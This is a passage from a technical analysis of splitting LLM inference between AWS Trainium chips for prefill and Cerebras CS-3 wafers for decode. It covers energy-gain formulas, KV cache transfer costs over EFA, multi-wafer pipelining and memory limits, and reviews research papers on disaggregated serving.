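If *q* is a quarter of *P*, a fivefold gain per megawatt requires *f* = 84%. If *q* equals *P*, it requires 90%.

AWS can't choose *q* freely, because the prefill chips have to keep up. Suppose they process *e* times as many prompt tokens per joule as a CS-3. For each second that the CS-3 spends on decode, it would have spent *f*/(1 − *f*) seconds on the matching prefill, and the other chips do that work with 1/*e* of the energy. So *q* = *Pf*/[(1 − *f*)*e*], and the formula simplifies to

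gain per megawatt = 1/[(1 − *f*) + *f*/*e*]

The gain cannot exceed *e*, however long the prompts and short the answers. The peak specifications give *e* = 4.4 for Trainium3, which would rule out a fivefold gain per megawatt. A fivefold gain would require *f* = 89% if *e* were 10, and *f* = 84% if *e* were 23, the H200's figure for GPT-OSS-120B. Trainium3's real *e* is unknown because it depends on an unpublished power figure and on software that AWS is still working on. It is probably well above 4.4, because the wafer fell far short of its peak in the MeshRT tests.

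The same reasoning applies to the split system that Cerebras already runs with AMD chips. If that system really gained a factor of five per megawatt, AMD's chips must do prefill at least five times as efficiently as the CS-3, unless the split helped in some other way.

The actual gain may differ from the formula's result. Freeing SRAM for more users' caches lets a CS-3 fill more of its idle blocks, and the CS-3 no longer has to interrupt users' answers to read another user's prompt. Both effects would make the gain larger than calculated. However, the formula leaves out the energy and delay of sending the KV cache across the network, and it assumes that another prompt is always ready to decode. It also assumes that every machine always draws its full rated power.

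### Why decode dominates on GPUs

In the MeshRT measurements, the ratio of prefill speed to decode speed depends heavily on the machine. In the mode with the highest output, eight CS-3s running GPT-OSS-120B can read about 338,000 prompt tokens per second or write 159,000 answer tokens per second, a ratio of about 2 to 1. A group of H200s with similar power can read 7.4 million or write 138,000, a ratio of 54 to 1.

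A request with a 4,000-token prompt and a 400-token answer takes up 11.8 milliseconds of the CS-3s' time for prefill and 2.5 for decode, so *f* is 82%. On the GPUs, the same request takes 0.5 milliseconds for prefill and 2.9 for decode, so *f* is 16%. These times are one request's share of machines that serve many users at once, and each user waits much longer. Amazon's description of decode as the larger part of inference time fits the GPUs, but Cerebras's fivefold claim requires *f* to be around the CS-3s' 82%.

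In this mode the two systems generate tokens at nearly the same total rate, and the difference comes almost entirely from the wafer's slow prefill. The wafer's fast decode matters when both systems run for speed, because the GPUs' total output then falls to about 5,500 tokens per second, while the CS-3s still produce 58,000. Prefill takes 73% of the CS-3s' time for the same request, compared with about 2% of the GPUs'.

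The 73% figure is more relevant for customers who pay for speed, and it gives only a 3.7-fold gain per CS-3. At those settings, a fivefold gain requires prompts about 15 times as long as the answers, compared with about nine times in the high-output mode.

### Prompt length, answer length and cached prompts

A coding agent usually resends the whole conversation each time it acts, and most of it is unchanged. If the service has kept the KV cache from the previous turn, it has to prefill only the new tokens, so *f* depends more on how many there are than on the length of the prompt.

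Xie, Nanos and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from popular coding tools and found a median prompt of about 96,300 tokens. The table uses the CS-3 rates for GPT-OSS-120B in the high-output mode, and its last column uses an *e* of 23. The answer lengths and cached shares are illustrative.

| Prompt (tokens) | Share already cached | Answer (tokens) | *f* | Gain per CS-3 | Gain per megawatt |
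|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | none | 2,000 | 11% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4,000 | none | 1,000 | 65% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 4,000 | none | 400 | 82% | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 96,300 | none | 1,000 | 98% | 46 | 16 |
| 96,300 | 90% | 1,000 | 82% | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 96,300 | 98% | 1,000 | 47% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The rows with long prompts are rough estimates, because He, Xu and colleagues measured these rates with about 4,000 tokens of context. Longer contexts slow both stages, and decode still has to read the cached tokens. Even so, the result depends heavily on the cached share. Raising that share from 90% to 98% cuts the new text by four-fifths and lowers the gain per CS-3 from more than five to less than two.

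The table makes Cerebras's November result, also for GPT-OSS-120B, easier to believe. If AMD's chips are as efficient at prefill as the H200, a fivefold gain per megawatt would need about eleven uncached prompt tokens for each answer token, which is plausible for a public service with a lot of coding traffic. Talpade does not give the traffic mix, so it is impossible to tell whether Bedrock's customers would see the same gain.

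Such swings are a risk for anyone who has to fix the ratio of prefill to decode hardware in advance. Xie, Shan and colleagues cite two recent examples: reasoning models made answers longer, and then agents' reuse of cached prompts reduced the computation needed for prefill. If AWS installed enough Trainium for prompts that are 90% cached and the share rose to 98%, four-fifths of those chips would be idle in the split service. AWS could cope with that better than most, since it could use the idle Trainium servers for other models. Surplus CS-3s would be harder to reuse because they are much less efficient at anything except decode.

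## Calculations of the cost of moving data between the machines

Running prefill on Trainium saves the CS-3 a lot of work, but the KV cache then has to be sent to the CS-3 for decoding. The delay this adds depends on the size of the cache, the speed of the links, and how much of the transfer can overlap with other work.

### The handoff, step by step

AWS and Cerebras have published only an outline of the handoff. In their March announcements, they named the machines and the network but not the software that connects them.

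AWS's *Disaggregated Inference [BETA]* describes in more detail a related system that splits the work between two groups of Trainium servers, and the new service probably follows a similar sequence. A program called a router passes each request to a prefill server and a decode server at the same time. The prefill server processes the prompt and signals that the cache is ready. Once the decode server has room for another user, it fetches the cache, which moves directly from one Trainium chip's memory to the other's. The request then joins the decode server's next batch.

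During the transfer, the prefill server starts on the next prompt and the decode server continues with other users' answers. On a machine that does both prefill and decode, each new prompt interrupts everyone else's answers. AWS estimates that with eight users in a batch, each request is interrupted seven times on average, whereas in the split system it waits only for its own transfer.

In the new service, CS-3s replace the decode server. A large model's layers occupy several wafers, so the software presumably divides the cache by layer and sends each part to the wafer that holds that layer. Decode can begin only after the keys and values reach the SRAM of the cores that will use them.

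The transfer software is probably KV Portal, which Cerebras uses in its later split systems. Talpade lists it as a Cerebras component even for partners that bring their own routing and prefill software, so AWS would need it or an equivalent. GeekRadar reports that in the version with Nvidia, KV Portal runs on the prefill GPUs, and Nvidia's Dynamo software routes and schedules requests. By analogy, AWS would need KV Portal to run on Trainium servers and send data over EFA. Another option is NIXL, an Nvidia library that moves KV caches between prefill and decode servers. AWS's *NIXL with EFA to accelerate LLM inference at scale is available* (2026) announced support for it.

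### Remote direct memory access over EFA

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets servers exchange data without passing it through their operating systems. A program sets aside an area of memory and gives the other machine the area's address and an access key. The network cards can then move data directly between the two machines' memories. An RDMA write sends data to the other machine, and an RDMA read fetches data from it. Trainium3 servers support both, according to AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*.

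EFA provides RDMA through Amazon's own protocol, Scalable Reliable Datagram (SRD). A conventional RDMA connection sends all its packets along one route, where a single congested switch can delay them. SRD spreads them over many routes, so they can arrive out of order. Each write specifies its destination address, so the data still ends up in the right place. But a message marking the end of the transfer can arrive before the last of the data, and a CS-3 that acted on it would start answering from an incomplete cache.

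In *A Practitioner Guide to AWS EFA Programming*, Zhou and Xu (2026) solve this by numbering the writes. The receiver holds back the final signal until every write with a lower number has arrived. Zhou and Xu, one of whom works for AWS, also found that EFA matches Nvidia's and Broadcom's network cards for messages of dozens of megabytes or more. EFA is slower for small messages, with round trips of 15–25 microseconds compared with about 10. The slower round trips hardly matter for a KV cache, which runs to gigabytes.

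AWS's EFA documentation lists direct transfers between the network card and the AI chip as available on Trainium2 servers but not on Trainium3 servers. If that is accurate, a Trainium3 server has to copy the cache into its ordinary memory before sending it, a step that AWS's Trainium-to-Trainium software avoids. However, the entry may be out of date.

The connection at the Cerebras end is even less clear. The CS-3 has twelve ordinary Ethernet ports. For the newer CS-4, Cerebras chose RoCE v2, a widely used standard for RDMA over Ethernet, according to the announcement carried by AI Infra Summit (2026). EFA cards use a different protocol, SRD, so they can't exchange data directly with a RoCE port. Xie, Shan and colleagues think Cerebras designed the CS-4's replaceable network module so that AWS could fit EFA cards. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* instead takes the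 view that the CS-4 receives Trainium's output over standard Ethernet.

Neither explanation covers the CS-3, the machine in the March announcement. One possibility is that AWS puts an EFA card in the server that accompanies each CS-3 and passes the KV cache on to the wafer from there. Xie, Nanos and colleagues describe this server as a conventional two-processor machine with 6 TB of memory for storing KV caches off the wafer.

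EFA traffic also can't cross Availability Zones, the separate groups of data centers that make up an AWS region. AWS therefore has to install the Trainium servers and the CS-3s in the same zone, and can't use spare Trainium chips in other zones to supply the CS-3s.

### How large the cache is and how long it takes to send

For a model with ordinary attention in every layer,

cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

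The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Each layer compares tokens in several ways at once, using separate sets of queries, keys and values called heads. Recent models often let several query heads share one key-value head, which makes the cache smaller.

A 70-billion-parameter model such as Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. With 16-bit values, which take two bytes each, the key-value cache takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. A 10,000-token prompt produces 3.3 GB, and a 100,000-token prompt produces 33 GB.

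The fastest EFA cards that Zhou and Xu tested run at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 50 GB per second. Xie, Nanos and colleagues put a CS-3's twelve ports at 1.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) in total. On the sending side, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* gives 3.2 Tb/s for a server with 16 Trainium2 chips, used here as a stand-in for a Trainium3 server.

| Link | Speed | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
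|---|---|---|---|
| One EFA card | 400 Gb/s | 66 ms | 655 ms |
| All the ports of one CS-3 | 1.2 Tb/s | 22 ms | 218 ms |
| All the EFA cards of one Trainium2 server | 3.2 Tb/s | 8 ms | 82 ms |

Storing the cache at 8 bits would halve these times. Cerebras uses four CS-3s for Llama 70B. Together they can receive 4.8 Tb/s, so the sending server would be the bottleneck.

These delays add to the time to first token, the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the answer begin. AWS puts 16 Trainium3 chips in a server. At half their peak speed, and with the work perfectly shared, they would need about 77 ms to prefill 10,000 tokens. Sending the cache through one EFA card afterwards would nearly double the wait, to 143 ms. For 100,000 tokens, prefill would take about 1.4 seconds, and the transfer would bring the total to 2 seconds. The transfer adds proportionally less to the longer prompt because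 the cache grows in proportion to the prompt's length, while the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of that length.

Few people would notice a 66 ms delay, but 655 ms is substantial for a service whose selling point is speed. At 1,000 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes one second to generate, so the transfer would add about two-thirds to that time. On a GPU generating 100 tokens per second, the same answer takes ten seconds, and the transfer would add less than 7%.

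AWS could make the delay less obvious by sending the user the first token straight from Trainium, which has computed that token's probabilities by the end of prefill. The pause would then come after the first token instead of before it.

### Sending the cache layer by layer

AWS can hide most of the delay by starting the transfer earlier. Once the first layer has processed the whole prompt, its keys and values are final, so the server can send them while it computes the second layer. It can then send the second layer's while it computes the third. Momento's *Disaggregated Inference, Part 2* calls this layer-wise streaming and credits it to Mooncake, the system behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models.

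If prefill takes time *P*, the whole transfer takes *T*, and the model has *L* equal layers, then

added delay = *T*/*L* when *T* is no longer than *P*

added delay = *T* − *P* + *P*/*L* when *T* is longer

In the first case, only the last layer's transfer remains when prefill ends. With one EFA card, the added delay falls from 66 ms to 0.8 ms for 10,000 tokens and from 655 ms to 8 ms for 100,000. Each layer's share of the 10,000-token cache is 41 MB, which is large enough for EFA to run efficiently. For a 1,000-token prompt, each layer's share is only 4 MB, but the whole transfer takes under 7 ms anyway.

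In the beta software for Trainium, by contrast, the decode server requests the cache only after prefill has finished. AWS would have to change that order to stream the cache during prefill. If the cache streams directly into the wafer's SRAM, the CS-3 must reserve space for it from the beginning of prefill. For the 100,000-token prompt, that space would be reserved for 1.4 seconds before the cache was complete, which is longer than the CS-3 needs to generate a 1,000-token answer. Streaming into the companion server's memory would avoid reserving SRAM that early. Four wafers could then load the 33 GB cache through their own ports in about 55 ms.

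Streaming works less well when most of the prompt is already in a cache from the previous turn, as is common with coding agents. If 90% of a 96,300-token prompt is cached on the Trainium side, prefill of the remaining tokens takes about 0.18 seconds on 16 chips. The CS-3 still needs the full 32 GB cache, which takes 0.63 seconds to send through one card, so the added delay is about 0.45 seconds. It would be better to keep the old part of the cache near the CS-3, so that only about 3 GB has to cross EFA. AWS's beta software does not support automatic reuse of cached prompts in a split system, so AWS has to add that feature or use other software.

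A transfer uses network capacity even when its delay is hidden. One EFA card can carry at most fifteen 10,000-token caches per second, or one and a half 100,000-token caches. AWS has to provide enough cards for the total traffic as well as for the individual user.

### Spreading a model over several wafers

The largest models need far more than one wafer's 44 GB of SRAM. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters, as an example. At 4 bits each, its weights take up 1.5 TB, or about 16 GB for each of its 93 layers.

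In 24 of the layers, every token attends to all earlier tokens, so these layers need a KV cache that grows with the text. Chieng gives each of these layers its own wafer and leaves the remaining memory for the cache. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a small, fixed-size summary. Two of these layers fit on one wafer, so they need 35 wafers, bringing the total to 59.

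The wafers work as a pipeline, and the weights stay in place on each one. The first wafer runs its layers and passes the results, called activations, to the second, and so on until the last wafer produces a token. The token then returns to the first wafer for the next pass.

The CS-3's limited external bandwidth makes this arrangement necessary. Its ports carry 150 GB per second, about 1/140,000 of the memory bandwidth inside the wafer. Bringing in one 16 GB layer from outside would take more than a tenth of a second. Dividing a layer between wafers would avoid that, but the wafers would have to exchange partial results within every layer. Activations for a 70-billion-parameter model come to only about 16 kilobytes per token, which the ports can send in roughly a tenth of a microsecond.

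The delay of each hop matters more than its bandwidth. Chieng gives about 2 microseconds per hop, so 59 hops take 118 microseconds per token. Even if computation took no time, this delay would limit one user to about 8,500 tokens per second. Chieng's figure applies to the newer wafer systems with direct links. Xie, Shan and colleagues give 5 microseconds for the CS-3, which lowers the limit to about 3,400. If the wafers communicated over EFA, at roughly 10 microseconds each way, the limit would be about 1,700. AWS therefore has good reason to use EFA only for the KV cache and leave traffic between wafers on Cerebras's network.

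A single user's token occupies one wafer at a time, so the other 58 are idle unless they are processing other users' tokens. Chieng adds that Cerebras uses stages smaller than a whole wafer in practice, so filling the pipeline takes even more requests than in this example.

### The memory limit on simultaneous requests

Every request in the pipeline needs its own KV cache, and the caches have to fit in the SRAM that the weights leave free. In the Kimi K3 example, each wafer with a full-attention layer has 28 GB left. The maximum number of requests is

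28 GB / (tokens per request × cache bytes per token in one layer)

Chieng assumes 256,000 tokens per request and an 8-bit cache. If a layer stored keys and values of the same dimensions as Llama 3 70B's, each request would take 0.52 GB and 53 would fit, fewer than one for each of the 59 wafers. Kimi K3's limit depends on how compactly it stores the cache. Some recent models, including DeepSeek's, compress their keys and values heavily, which allows many more requests.

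For the 70-billion-parameter model, long contexts quickly reduce the number of caches that fit. Four wafers have 176 GB of memory. The weights take 140 GB at 16 bits or 70 GB at 8 bits, and the table assumes that all the remaining memory is available for caches of the same precision.

| Tokens per request | Simultaneous requests at 16 bits | Simultaneous requests at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 109 | 646 |
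| 10,000 | 10 | 64 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 6 |

At 16-bit precision with a 100,000-token context, the system can serve only one user, and three of its four wafers are idle at any moment. Each additional user would need another 33 GB of cache, which is three-quarters of a wafer's memory. A single Trainium3 chip has enough HBM for four caches of this size.

Xie, Shan and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need a minimum of about 20 Cerebras systems at a context of one million tokens. Serving 256 requests at once would take about 40. They used their own calculator for these estimates, but the logic is the same as in Chieng's example.

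When Xie, Nanos and colleagues published their analysis in May 2026, Cerebras allowed at most 128,000 tokens on its public services. Almost half of the coding-agent requests they collected were longer. According to the analysts, Cerebras builds its service around an assumed average request of 64,000 tokens, which they consider an artifact of the 128,000-token limit.

The companion server's 6 TB can store the caches of users who are between turns, but not of users whose answers the CS-3 is generating, because decode reads the cache for every token. Moving a 3.3 GB cache through the ports of four wafers takes 5.5 ms, which would limit a user to about 180 tokens per second.

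Splitting the work with Trainium helps more modestly. On a CS-3 working alone, a request takes up SRAM while the machine is still reading the prompt. In the split system, the cache can stay in Trainium's much larger memory until the CS-3 has room, so the scarce SRAM holds mostly requests that are producing tokens. The maximum number of requests the CS-3 can decode at once stays about the same.

A more radical approach would be to leave the caches in HBM permanently. The chips with HBM would do the attention calculations, and the wafers would do the rest of each layer. Xie, Shan and colleagues say that Cerebras claims to support this. AWS has not announced it. This division would require a round trip between the chips and the wafers in every layer. At 20 microseconds each over EFA, the round trips for the 80 layers would take 1.6 ms per token and limit speed to about 600 tokens per second.

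### Different number formats

Trainium3 and the WSE-3 are fastest with different number formats. AWS lists 8-bit floating-point numbers for Trainium3, and the MXFP8 and MXFP4 formats, in which a block of numbers shares a scaling factor. Xie, Nanos and colleagues list 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers for the WSE-3. A KV cache in the format that is fastest on Trainium3 may therefore need conversion before the CS-3 can use it.

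Converting ordinary 8-bit floating-point numbers to 16 bits doubles their size without losing information, so it makes sense to send the cache at 8 bits and convert it on arrival. Converting floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers involves rounding, because integers are evenly spaced while floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. The rounding errors are usually small, but engineers would have to check that they don't make a model's answers worse over long contexts.

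The two machines may also divide the cache differently. A group of Trainium chips might split it by attention head, while the wafers split it by layer and then among hundreds of thousands of cores. Neither company has explained how it handles either conversion.

### Uneven workloads and idle machines

AWS's beta documentation gives an example of the balance problem. If the prefill servers can handle four requests per second and the decode servers two, the service handles two. AWS plans to vary the number of servers of each kind, though the beta supports only one of each. If prefill and decode both run on Trainium, the operator can switch a server from one job to the other, but in the split with Cerebras, Trainium servers can't replace missing CS-3s without a large loss of speed.

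The router can avoid the transfer for some requests by sending them directly to the CS-3 for both stages. Modular's *Prefill decode disaggregation* says that this is often faster for short prompts, and for prompts whose beginning the decode machine has already cached. Modular, which makes inference software, saw performance fall by 20–30% in its own tests of split systems when the workload was too small or the setup was poorly tuned. Those tests used GPUs, so the loss may be different with Trainium and the CS-3, but AWS has little to gain from using a second machine for a 500-token prompt. CS-3s that are waiting for Trainium could also prefill prompts themselves.

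Work also needs to be spread evenly across the servers within each group. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes a router that does this by estimating how many prompt and answer tokens each server still has to process. Counting requests would be misleading because one may contain 200 tokens and the next 100,000. Cloudflare had to retune its system after a public launch because customers' mix of prompts and answers had changed drastically, and AWS should expect to do the same on Bedrock.

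In the design that Cerebras announced with Nvidia, operators can move GPUs between prefill and other work as demand changes. AWS could do the same with Trainium, but only within the Availability Zone where the CS-3s are.

### Failures in the middle of an answer

A split request depends on more machines than an ordinary one, and its failures are harder to trace. Nancy Zheng, who leads inference engineering at Cerebras, mentions both problems but no solutions in the summary of a November talk at QCon San Francisco, *Inside the Disaggregated Architecture Serving LLM Inference* (2026).

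Network failures may be less of a problem than wafer failures. Zhou and Xu never saw an EFA transfer fail after repeated attempts, an error they often saw on other makers' cards under heavy load. A failed wafer would affect every request in the pipeline, because each request has part of its cache there. If each of 59 wafers worked 99.9% of the time, and failures were independent, all 59 would be working at once only 94% of the time. Cerebras would need spare wafers or a second copy of the pipeline to do better.

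The service could recover an interrupted answer by treating the text generated so far as part of the prompt. If a CS-3 fails after generating 500 tokens in reply to a 10,000-token prompt, Trainium can prefill all 10,500 tokens and send the new cache to another group of CS-3s. On the assumptions above, with one EFA card and no streaming, this takes about 0.15 seconds, plus the time to detect the failure and find a free pipeline. At 100,000 tokens it takes about two seconds. Storing a copy of the cache would avoid repeating the prefill, but the service would have to update the copy as the answer grew.

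## Laboratory experiments on separating prefill from decode

The calculations so far assume a steady supply of requests, but real users send prompts at random moments. Much of the case for separating prefill from decode is that it reduces the resulting collisions between requests. Researchers have tested separation since 2023, mostly with GPUs for both stages. A few papers from 2026 use different kinds of chip for the two stages, which is closer to what AWS and Cerebras plan.

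### How prompts hold up answers

On a machine that runs both stages, one person's prompt can delay everyone else's answer. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for Falcon-180B, an open model with 180 billion weights, on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. A decode pass that gave 32 users one token each took about 200 milliseconds, while prefill of a single 4,000-token prompt took about 1,150 milliseconds. If the prefill runs first, all 32 users wait more than a second for their next token.

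Processing the prompt in the same pass as the answers still delays the answers, because every request has to wait for the whole pass to finish. Agrawal and colleagues found that such combined passes could take 28 times as long as decode alone.

An operator can make these collisions rarer by sending each machine fewer requests, but then needs more machines. In *DistServe*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how many requests a GPU could handle with a 13-billion-parameter model, 512-token prompts and 64-token answers. They set one limit on the wait for the first token and another on the time per token after that, and required 90% of requests to meet both. One A100 GPU running both stages could handle 1.6 requests per second. An A100 that did only prefill handled 5.6, and one that did only decode handled 10. Two GPUs for prefill and one for decode could therefore handle 10 requests per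 second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU running both stages.

Zhong and colleagues call this measure *goodput*, the highest request rate at which a set share of requests meets the time limits. The doubling in their example required no special hardware, since all three GPUs were the same. AWS and Cerebras hope to gain both from removing collisions and from using a chip suited to each stage, but most of the experiments test only the removal of collisions.

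### Splitwise, DistServe and Mooncake

*Splitwise* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) was an exception because it used different chips from the start. It measured Llama2-70B and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM on A100s and the newer H100s, then simulated whole clusters using records of coding and chat requests to Microsoft's services. The best split designs delivered 1.4 times the throughput of clusters in which every machine ran both stages, at 20% lower cost, or 2.35 times the throughput for the same cost and power.

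One of their designs used H100s for prefill and A100s for decode, according to the survey of earlier work in *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). The H100 has about three times the A100's arithmetic speed but only about 1.6 times its memory bandwidth, so decode would leave much of the H100's expensive arithmetic capacity idle. AWS's design follows the same reasoning, with a far more extreme decode chip.

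DistServe, which like Splitwise reached a major conference in 2024, ran on real hardware, with 32 A100 GPUs in four servers. Zhong and colleagues tested it on versions of OPT, Meta's open model family, with 13, 66 and 175 billion parameters. They compared it with two programs that run both stages on the same GPUs. One was vLLM, widely used open-source software that at the time processed new prompts before continuing answers in progress. The other was Microsoft's DeepSpeed-MII, which splits long prompts into pieces.

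| Task | Request rate relative to vLLM | Request rate relative to DeepSpeed-MII |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.0–4.6 times | 1.6–7.4 times |
| Code completion | 5.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Summarizing documents | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |

The paper's headline figure of 7.4 is the highest result in a wide range. DeepSpeed-MII did better on larger models. In the coding and summarizing tests, which used the 66-billion-parameter model, DistServe's lead was less than twofold. The coding result is also weak evidence about today's coding agents, because it came from 164 short programming problems, while agents send prompts of tens of thousands of tokens.

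Sending the KV cache took less than 0.1% of the total time, even for the largest model. The links between the servers ran at only 25 gigabits per second, so DistServe placed matching layers of the prefill and decode copies of the model in the same server and used the much faster connections inside it. AWS can't do this with Trainium and the CS-3, which are in separate machines.

In *Mooncake* (2024), Qin, Li and colleagues tested the system of the same name, which runs Moonshot AI's Kimi models, on servers with eight Nvidia A800 GPUs each. To protect company secrets, they replaced Kimi with a dummy model built like Llama2-70B, then replayed about 23,000 real requests with their original timing. The prompts averaged about 8,000 tokens and the answers fewer than 200. Mooncake, using ten servers for prefill and ten for decode, handled about 75% more requests than vLLM did on twenty servers.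 Nearly all of Mooncake's requests stayed under a tenth of a second per token, compared with 57% of vLLM's.

On two public collections of long documents, the gains were 20% and 40%. The 525% gain in the paper's abstract comes from artificial requests with prompts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. In that test, vLLM handled requests one at a time because long prompts badly disrupted its decoding. It lost most of its capacity without batching, so the 525% reflects vLLM's trouble with long prompts more than the general benefit of separating prefill from decode.

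### Chunked prefill, the rival method

Agrawal and colleagues removed most of the stalls without a second group of machines. Their program, Sarathi-Serve, limits the number of tokens in each pass. It first includes one token for every user who is receiving an answer, then fills the remaining space with part of someone's prompt.

If the limit is 512 tokens per pass and 32 users are receiving answers, each pass has room for 480 prompt tokens, so a 4,800-token prompt takes ten passes. During those passes, each of the 32 users receives ten tokens, a little more slowly than usual but without interruption.

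Processing prompt tokens during decode adds little time because the GPU has unused computing capacity. With Llama2-70B on several A100s, the time for the main matrix multiplications hardly changed between 128 and 512 tokens.

Sarathi-Serve handled up to 2.6 times as many requests as vLLM with Mistral-7B on one A100, 3.7 times as many with Yi-34B on two, and 5.6 times as many with Falcon-180B on eight. The tests used shared ChatGPT conversations and summaries of scientific papers. In one test with Yi-34B and the scientific papers, Agrawal and colleagues found that processing prompts in chunks rather than whole cut the 99th-percentile pause between tokens from 1.38 seconds to 0.17, while the median wait for the first token rose only from 3.78 seconds to 3.90.

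These gains over vLLM are about as large as DistServe's, though the models and time limits differ. Better scheduling on one machine could therefore have produced much of what the early papers gained by separating the stages. Agrawal and colleagues left a direct comparison with separation to future work.

Chunking does add overhead, because each piece of a prompt has to read the cached keys and values of all the earlier pieces. A prompt in ten pieces requires 45 such reads. Zhong and colleagues argue that this overhead becomes serious with long contexts. Sarathi-Serve's measurements suggest that it is usually modest. Pieces of 512 tokens made prefill at most about 25% slower, and pieces of 2,048 tokens made almost no difference. Smaller pieces reduce the delays between later tokens but lengthen the wait for the first one, so the operator has to balance the two.

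Qin and colleagues considered chunked prefill for Mooncake but kept prefill and decode separate. They wanted to save GPU memory and to spread very long prompts over several servers, which suits prefill but not decode. A decode server in Mooncake can still take on a short prompt if it can process the prompt in one piece without slowing the answers too much.

Chunking should help a CS-3 less than a GPU, because the wafer doesn't have as much spare computing capacity. Chunks of a prompt could still use some of the areas of the wafer that are idle while a token is elsewhere in the pipeline. If Cerebras already schedules its machines this way, a CS-3 working alone competes better with the split system than the simple formulas imply.

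### When separation pays

By 2025 many companies were building split systems. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2025), all at Nvidia, investigated when these systems were worth using. They simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, running DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For each speed per user, they looked for the configuration with the most output per GPU. The machines running both stages could use chunked prefill, so the comparison was tougher for split systems than the one in Mooncake.

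Separation helped most when prompts were much longer than answers. A machine that runs both stages has to divide the model among its GPUs in a way that keeps answers fast, and that division can be poor for prefill. This matters little when prompts are short. When answers made up most of the traffic, chunked prefill worked well and separation helped little.

Larger models also gained more, with a rough threshold of 10 billion parameters. A small model fits on one or two GPUs, so there are few ways to divide it. A large model may need dozens of GPUs, which allows more ways to divide it, so prefill and decode can each use the one that works best.

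The gains also depended on the required speed and were clearest in the middle of the range. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that chunked prefill may be better at the slow end, for work that nobody is waiting for, because it keeps every GPU busy. Splitwise likewise showed no advantage in separating prefill from decode for batch jobs at high load. Even a GPU's fastest speeds are slow for a CS-3, so the simulations are a poor guide to the speeds that AWS wants to sell.

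All of these gains depend on having enough traffic to keep both stages busy. Mitra and colleagues simulated a data center with as many GPUs and requests as that required. An operator with only a few GPUs can't split them in a ratio such as seven to two, and has to leave some of them idle.

Choosing the wrong ratio of prefill to decode hardware can cancel the benefit. For DeepSeek-R1, 3.5 prefill GPUs for each decode GPU worked well when users accepted slow answers, but badly when they wanted fast ones. A ratio of 0.5 worked well for fast answers and badly for slow ones. The best ratio could therefore vary sevenfold with the speed required, even if the prompts stayed the same. The ratio also mattered in Mooncake's experiments on real hardware. Three prefill servers and one decode server beat four vLLM servers, but two of each took longer than vLLM to produce the first token.

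These findings largely support Cerebras's advice that separation suits large, stable workloads. A large workload keeps both the prefill and decode machines busy and allows a finer ratio between them. If the workload isn't stable, a ratio chosen for last month's traffic may be wrong for this month's. But the advice leaves out the balance between prompts and answers, which affected the results at least as much.

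"Stable" traffic can include very different requests, as long as the overall mix stays the same. Mitra and colleagues simulated the varied traffic of a real service, then repeated the simulation with every prompt and answer close to the median length, and got nearly the same results. This strengthens the case that Bedrock could use the split for a popular model even if each customer's requests vary.

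The mix drifts over time, but Qin and colleagues found demand steady enough to set the ratio in advance, with only small temporary imbalances. DistServe monitors its traffic and changes its plan when the pattern shifts, which is possible because any of its GPUs can run either stage. The change takes minutes, while real workloads tend to shift over hours. In Splitwise's simulations, a change of workload reduced the throughput of clusters with two kinds of GPU by 7%. The loss could be larger at AWS, because an A100 is only slow at prefill, while Trainium is far slower than a CS-3 at decode.

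### Different chips for prefill and decode

A chip that is mediocre overall can still be useful in a split system. *PDD* (2026) compares chips from five unnamed vendors with Nvidia's H100, using recent models in the GLM family. Four were slower than the H100 at both stages. The fifth reached 81% of the H100's speed in prefill and 210% in decode, so using it for both stages would waste its advantage in decode.

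The CS-3 is far more lopsided than that in the MeshRT measurements, so moving prefill to other hardware should help more with the CS-3 than with any pair of GPUs.

In *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), Wei, Wang and colleagues in Shanghai built a working system that uses four Tenstorrent chips, at about $1,300 each, for prefill and one A100 for decode. The Tenstorrent chips have ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. That is enough for prefill, which leaves about 97% of an A100's memory bandwidth unused with a 4,000-token prompt.

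They compared this system with two alternatives. In one, two A100s split the work as in DistServe. In the other, the A100 and the four Tenstorrent chips each ran both stages with chunked prefill, and the researchers divided the requests optimally between them. The table gives the goodput of the mixed system relative to the better alternative for four sizes of the open model Qwen3.

| Model size (parameters) | Prompt (tokens) | Answer (tokens) | Goodput relative to the better alternative |
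|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 512 | 512 | 0.5 |
| 8 billion | 1,024 | 384 | 2.3 |
| 14 billion | 2,048 | 256 | 3.2 |
| 32 billion | 4,096 | 64 | 1.1 |

The smallest model did badly because an A100 can prefill a short prompt faster than the Tenstorrent chips can. The fall in the last row is more surprising, since this workload has the longest prompts. The mixed system still beat the two A100s by 85%, but barely beat the same five chips when each of them ran both stages. With answers of only 64 tokens, the A100 probably had too little decoding to do and could have prefilled some of the prompts. Prompts can evidently be too long for a given ratio as well as too short. But the model and the prompt length change together in these tests, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

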